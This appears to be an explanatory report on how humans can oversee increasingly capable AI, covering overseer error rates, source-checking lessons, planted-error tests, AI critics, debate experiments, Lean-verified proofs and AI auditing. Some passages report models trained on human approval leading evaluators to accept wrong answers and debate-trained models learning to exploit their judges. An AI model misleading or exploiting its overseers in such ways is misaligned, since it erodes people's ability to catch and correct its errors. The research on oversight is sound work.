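Far fewer errors go undetected with the better system, even though the overseer has not improved. But 24 of every 25 objections she raises are now mistaken, so her colleagues would have good reason to stop listening. To keep a third of her objections correct, she would have to cut her false alarms from 10 per cent of correct outputs to about 0.9 per cent while still catching the same share of errors. An overseer can therefore become less useful as AI improves, even if her skill stays the same and the tasks don't get longer.

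The table assumes that she would still catch 44 per cent of the errors, but a better system's remaining errors may be harder to see, as experiments in 2024 suggested. Evaluators with limited time approved more of language models' wrong answers after developers trained the models on human approval. Those models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how often people miss current models' errors.

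Persuasive errors still misled doctors in the 2026 study of false reliance, but pathologists who could examine the tissue themselves seldom adopted their AI model's errors in a harmful way. No study has repeated the same test with successive generations of models and comparable experts, so nobody knows whether people now catch a smaller share of AI's errors than they did in 2024.

### How much could a better generation make up?

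In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists made about a third fewer mistakes than beginners when the suggested rating was wrong. This gives a rough idea of how much better overseers could become. But the experienced radiologists had years more practice, and two people with equal experience who were born 25 years apart would probably differ by less, so a third is a generous guess for how much a new generation could reduce mistakes.

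If the experts in the teaching-video study improved that much, they would miss 38 of every 100 planted errors instead of 56, a worthwhile improvement. But if the amount of AI work to be checked grew by half and its error rate stayed the same, about as many errors would get through as before. Organisations could hire more overseers to check the extra work, but they would then be keeping up through hiring rather than greater skill.

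A similar conclusion holds for longer tasks. Suppose the next generation could check work twice as long as today's overseers can, in the same time and just as reliably. No measured gain between generations has been shown to produce an improvement that large. Where checking gets harder in proportion to the length of the task, the improvement would take a generation to arrive but offset only one doubling of AI's time horizon, which takes months. Ten doublings would occur during a three-year degree at the current pace, or about five at the older pace of one every seven months.

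A more skilled generation of overseers could make a larger difference in open-ended work, if AI continues to improve more slowly there. If AI's horizon doubled every two years, the same improvement in human skill would keep overseers level with AI for two years instead of 3.6 months. But later cohorts would have to be better at judging such work, and the falling reading scores of today's 15-year-olds give little reason to expect that unless the way they learn changes.

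## Can training and tools make later overseers capable enough?

Most eighth-graders in ICILS could not describe a way to check whether a website was reliable. A teacher can explain in an hour or two how to check, and several research teams have tested whether students then do so.

### Lessons in checking sources

Professional fact checkers who land on an unfamiliar website soon open new tabs to find out who runs it before reading further, a habit known as lateral reading. Students, and even academics, more often stay on the page and judge it by its appearance.

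*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons in this habit in an urban district's high schools. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course, and comparison classes did not get them. Students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. The Stanford Graduate School of Education described the trial as the first randomised experiment with this curriculum in such a district.

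Shorter lessons and lessons without a live teacher also seem to work. Civic Online Reasoning, the project behind the curriculum, reports that University of Florida researchers improved eighth-graders' judgement of unfamiliar websites with a single 90-minute lesson. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added similar material to an online nutrition course that university students took in their own time. The students read laterally more often afterwards.

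These gains were statistically significant, so chance probably didn't cause them, but they may still have been small. It is also unclear how long they last. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 Canadian school students who took a similar course (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*), but only 994 sat a later follow-up test. The Stanford curriculum dates from 2019, so nobody can yet know whether the habit lasts even ten years, and an overseer would need it for a whole career.

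Lateral reading should help users check AI answers about public facts, since they can look for those facts elsewhere. But looking things up can also mislead people. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, even in a group that also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. People who search for phrases from an answer may mostly find pages that agree with it. These participants had no training in lateral reading, so trained readers might do better.

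There is weaker evidence that courses on how AI fails help, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice was flawed. One reason may be that a course ends before people find out which of their later judgements were wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend training that directs overseers' attention to relevant warning signs, and feedback on how past cases turned out. Organisations can provide both on the job.

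### Practice without AI and tests with planted errors

An overseer may have to take over and do the job unaided when the AI fails. More often, she has to notice a faulty output and override it. Regular practice without AI should keep her able to take over, and planted errors can test whether she notices faults.

The World Economic Forum essay notes that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and proposes that employers require people who work with AI to practise without it in the same way. It argues that this should be an institution's duty because good intentions are unreliable. One reason they are unreliable, which Gaube and colleagues note, is that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Setting aside half a day every two weeks for practice would take up 5 per cent of a firm's staff time, and few employees could decide to do that on their own.

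The comparison with pilots shows that an industry can impose such a rule, but not how much skill the rule preserves or how often people must practise. The practice needed probably differs between skills. The experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept most of their skill without special practice, whereas the accountants forgot whole routines. Half a day every two weeks would also only maintain what people have already learned, so newcomers would need much more.

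Airport security has long tested screeners with planted errors. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she caught it. The EU AI Act doesn't require such tests for people who oversee AI, although researchers have run similar ones on radiologists, doctors and teaching experts.

An organisation can estimate what share of an AI's errors an overseer catches by planting known errors among the outputs she checks. Her ordinary work does not reveal this share, because nobody knows how many errors she misses. It also contains few errors if the AI is rarely wrong. At one error in a hundred outputs, she will meet about ten in 1,000. If her employer plants 100 errors and she finds 44, her true rate is probably between 35 and 54 per cent. If it plants only 20 and she finds nine, the rate could be anywhere from 26 to 66 per cent,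 a range too wide to tell a weak overseer from a good one. The employer must also count how often she objects to correct outputs, because someone who flags everything will catch every error.

Planted errors also give overseers something to find, which should help them stay attentive. But whoever writes the errors can only include kinds they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the overseer would handle a failure that nobody has seen before.

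On very hard material, the examiners may get the answers wrong. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems that physicists wrote to test AI models. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When the organisers gave it the physicists' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it instead found subtle errors in those solutions, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50.

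### AI critics

Human experts can use the same ability to check work, including the work of other AI systems. Methods that let people judge work they could not judge unaided are called scalable oversight. The simplest is AI critique, in which one model produces an answer and another model, or a second copy of the same one, lists possible faults and where they are. The overseer then decides whether each alleged fault is real.

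*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that works in much the same way but checks legal paperwork instead of AI output. A court can issue a default judgment if a defendant does not respond and the claim meets certain requirements. For each case, the assistant flags requirements that may not be met and cites evidence from the file, and the reviewer decides whether each one is satisfied. Court staff usually spend about four minutes on a case, so showing them where to look could matter a great deal. The experimenters gave reviewers ten minutes per case and counted any requirement a reviewer had not reached as satisfied. An employer that used the same rule would approve whatever its overseers did not have time to check.

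A critic is most useful to someone who can tell whether its objections are right. The physicist Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in the physics test, now gives Astra one of his old papers a day, and according to Kagan-Kans it finds something to comment on in nearly every one. Karch can judge an objection to his own paper much more easily than he could find the mistake himself, but a person without his training could not rely on that advantage.

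Recchia and colleagues tested people in that weaker position in their other experiment, in which 192 participants answered two-choice questions that were hard for non-specialists. Participants could discuss the questions with GPT-4, which answered 75 per cent of them correctly by itself, and they knew it was usually right. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. Those arguments made people more accurate on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a three-point loss on the questions it got right would cancel a nine-point gain on those it got wrong.

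Earlier research had been more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those results and suggest that participants just gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. If that explanation is correct, the benefit came from human knowledge that the model lacked, and will shrink as models know more.

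### Debate between models

Debate is meant to work even when the judge knows less than the AI. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with human judges in the following way:

1. The judge chooses between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, and rates her confidence from 0 to 100.
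2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend one statement each, whatever the truth.
3. Both write up to 100 words at the same time. They do this three times, and can answer what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

One of the subjects was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half the judges began with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one, so that the experiment could test whether debate corrects mistaken people without misleading the others. Another group talked with a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

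| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Individual judges clearly improved after reading a debate. However, the percentages imply that there were only about 92 judges, so their final score of 57.6 per cent could still come from guessing. Voting gave better results, although Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgements they had already collected instead of running a separate experiment. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

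Confident judges were also more often correct. Among judges who read debates, 61 per cent chose correctly, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist. But only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident, so the specialist would still see most of the cases.

These results fit the mixed record that Carro and colleagues summarise. In 2022 experiments, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge does not and can prove it, for example by quoting the source.

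AI judges cannot simply replace human ones either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent (a drop that could be due to chance).

### Does the overseer have to trust the assistant?

An overseer who needs AI to check an answer may be just as unable to check the AI's help. Recchia and colleagues call this a potential "dependency trap", because people want AI help where human judgement is unreliable, yet need that judgement to know whether the help is reliable.

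Supporters of debate reply that the judge doesn't need to trust either debater, because each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the dispute should narrow to a point the judge can check herself. Researchers can also test the method on questions that specialists can answer, by seeing whether non-specialists with AI help reach the same answers. If they do, researchers have some reason to trust the method without relying on the assistant's word.

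The reply works less well when both debaters are copies of one model, because neither can point out a mistake they both make. Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained by debate did this. They also cite another experiment in which models trained by debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how their work was scored than models trained on AI feedback. Both experiments used AI judges, so it isn't clear how easily debaters would learn to exploit human judges.

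Simply accepting an AI's answer is also a harder alternative for debate to beat than consulting the single adviser in the experiment. That adviser had to defend false statements as well as true ones, so believing it could not help much. But when Carro and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 the questions directly, it was right 85 per cent of the time, despite being an older and weaker model than the debaters. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the human judges did after a debate. Debate is worth the effort mainly when the overseer cannot assume the AI is trying to answer honestly.

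Even then, debate's advantage may not last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who measured how often a weaker AI successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games. For a given gap in strength, debate had the highest success rate, but the rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. Better debaters can help human judges only as far as the judges can follow their arguments, which is one reason subject knowledge still matters.

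### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, overseers can check an AI's work without trusting its explanations. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. Lean, a widely used program for this, accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive the accompanying text is.

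But Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as someone has written it, which may not be what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, although no one could prove it. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

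In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think that Lean had confirmed the whole result.

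The same month, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematically well-defined theory. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the proof ran to 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, examined it. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the result is part of.

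The committee concentrated on what Lean could not settle. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether the definitions and statements in the code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November they reported, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that the theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak", because a theory could satisfy it without being Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

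They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean could not have caught this because it checks only whether a conclusion follows, so people who know the field's history have to check attribution.

Machine checking still saves people a lot of work. The Xena blog describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of code, not counting the proof, but a person needs to read only the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, about 2 per cent, to know what the theorem means. Reading those lines takes an expert, though, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups.

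A checked proof can also leave experts without an explanation. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen calls an OpenAI proof that builds on his own work "interesting but opaque". He thinks he could perhaps check its calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. This doesn't make the proof less correct, but it could matter for later overseers if they study such proofs and learn little about where the next statement might go wrong.

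Few overseers can use this method, because it requires them to state precisely in Lean what counts as a good result. A bank can do this for a payment program that must never charge a customer twice, but a hospital deciding whether to close a ward cannot.

### Who will audit AI?

These methods all need skilled people, and experience with mathematics suggests there may be too few. Five eminent researchers spent about a month on the first Yang–Mills submission. Douglas and colleagues plan to recruit more experts but cannot promise to review every other proof they receive. They released OpenAI's remaining material labelled as unassessed. Anyone with the right training can check the code in OpenAI's other papers, but Xena notes that nobody has yet done so systematically.

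AI auditing is only beginning to become a profession. In 2025 ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists, introduced a certification called Advanced in AI Audit, which it describes as the first advanced AI credential designed specifically for experienced auditors. Candidates must already hold an auditing qualification, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor. This may be an advantage, since they already know how to gather evidence and question what a client tells them before they specialise in AI.

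There seems to be no public count of AI auditors. ISACA has more than 195,000 members, according to its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), but many do not audit, and few can have specialised in AI so soon. In that survey, only 11 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards when they introduce AI. ISACA also argues, in an article promoting the certification, that inadequate training programmes leave many workers unprepared for AI auditing and governance. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells training and certificates, but the shortage of reviewers in mathematics makes the claim plausible.

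The certificate requires an exam, according to *Certification* on O*NET OnLine, a US government careers site. Holders renew it every three years through continuing education, without another exam. AI changes so much in three years that an auditor could hold a valid certificate without ever having shown that she can find faults in the systems she now examines.

Auditors can learn about new kinds of failure through continuing education, but attending a course is weak evidence that they would recognise one. At each certification renewal, ISACA could instead ask holders to examine the records of a current AI system in which it had planted faults. The test would cost more than counting course hours, and ISACA would have to rewrite it every time. But it would produce figures that no one has now on how many faults qualified auditors catch and whether newer auditors catch more than older ones.
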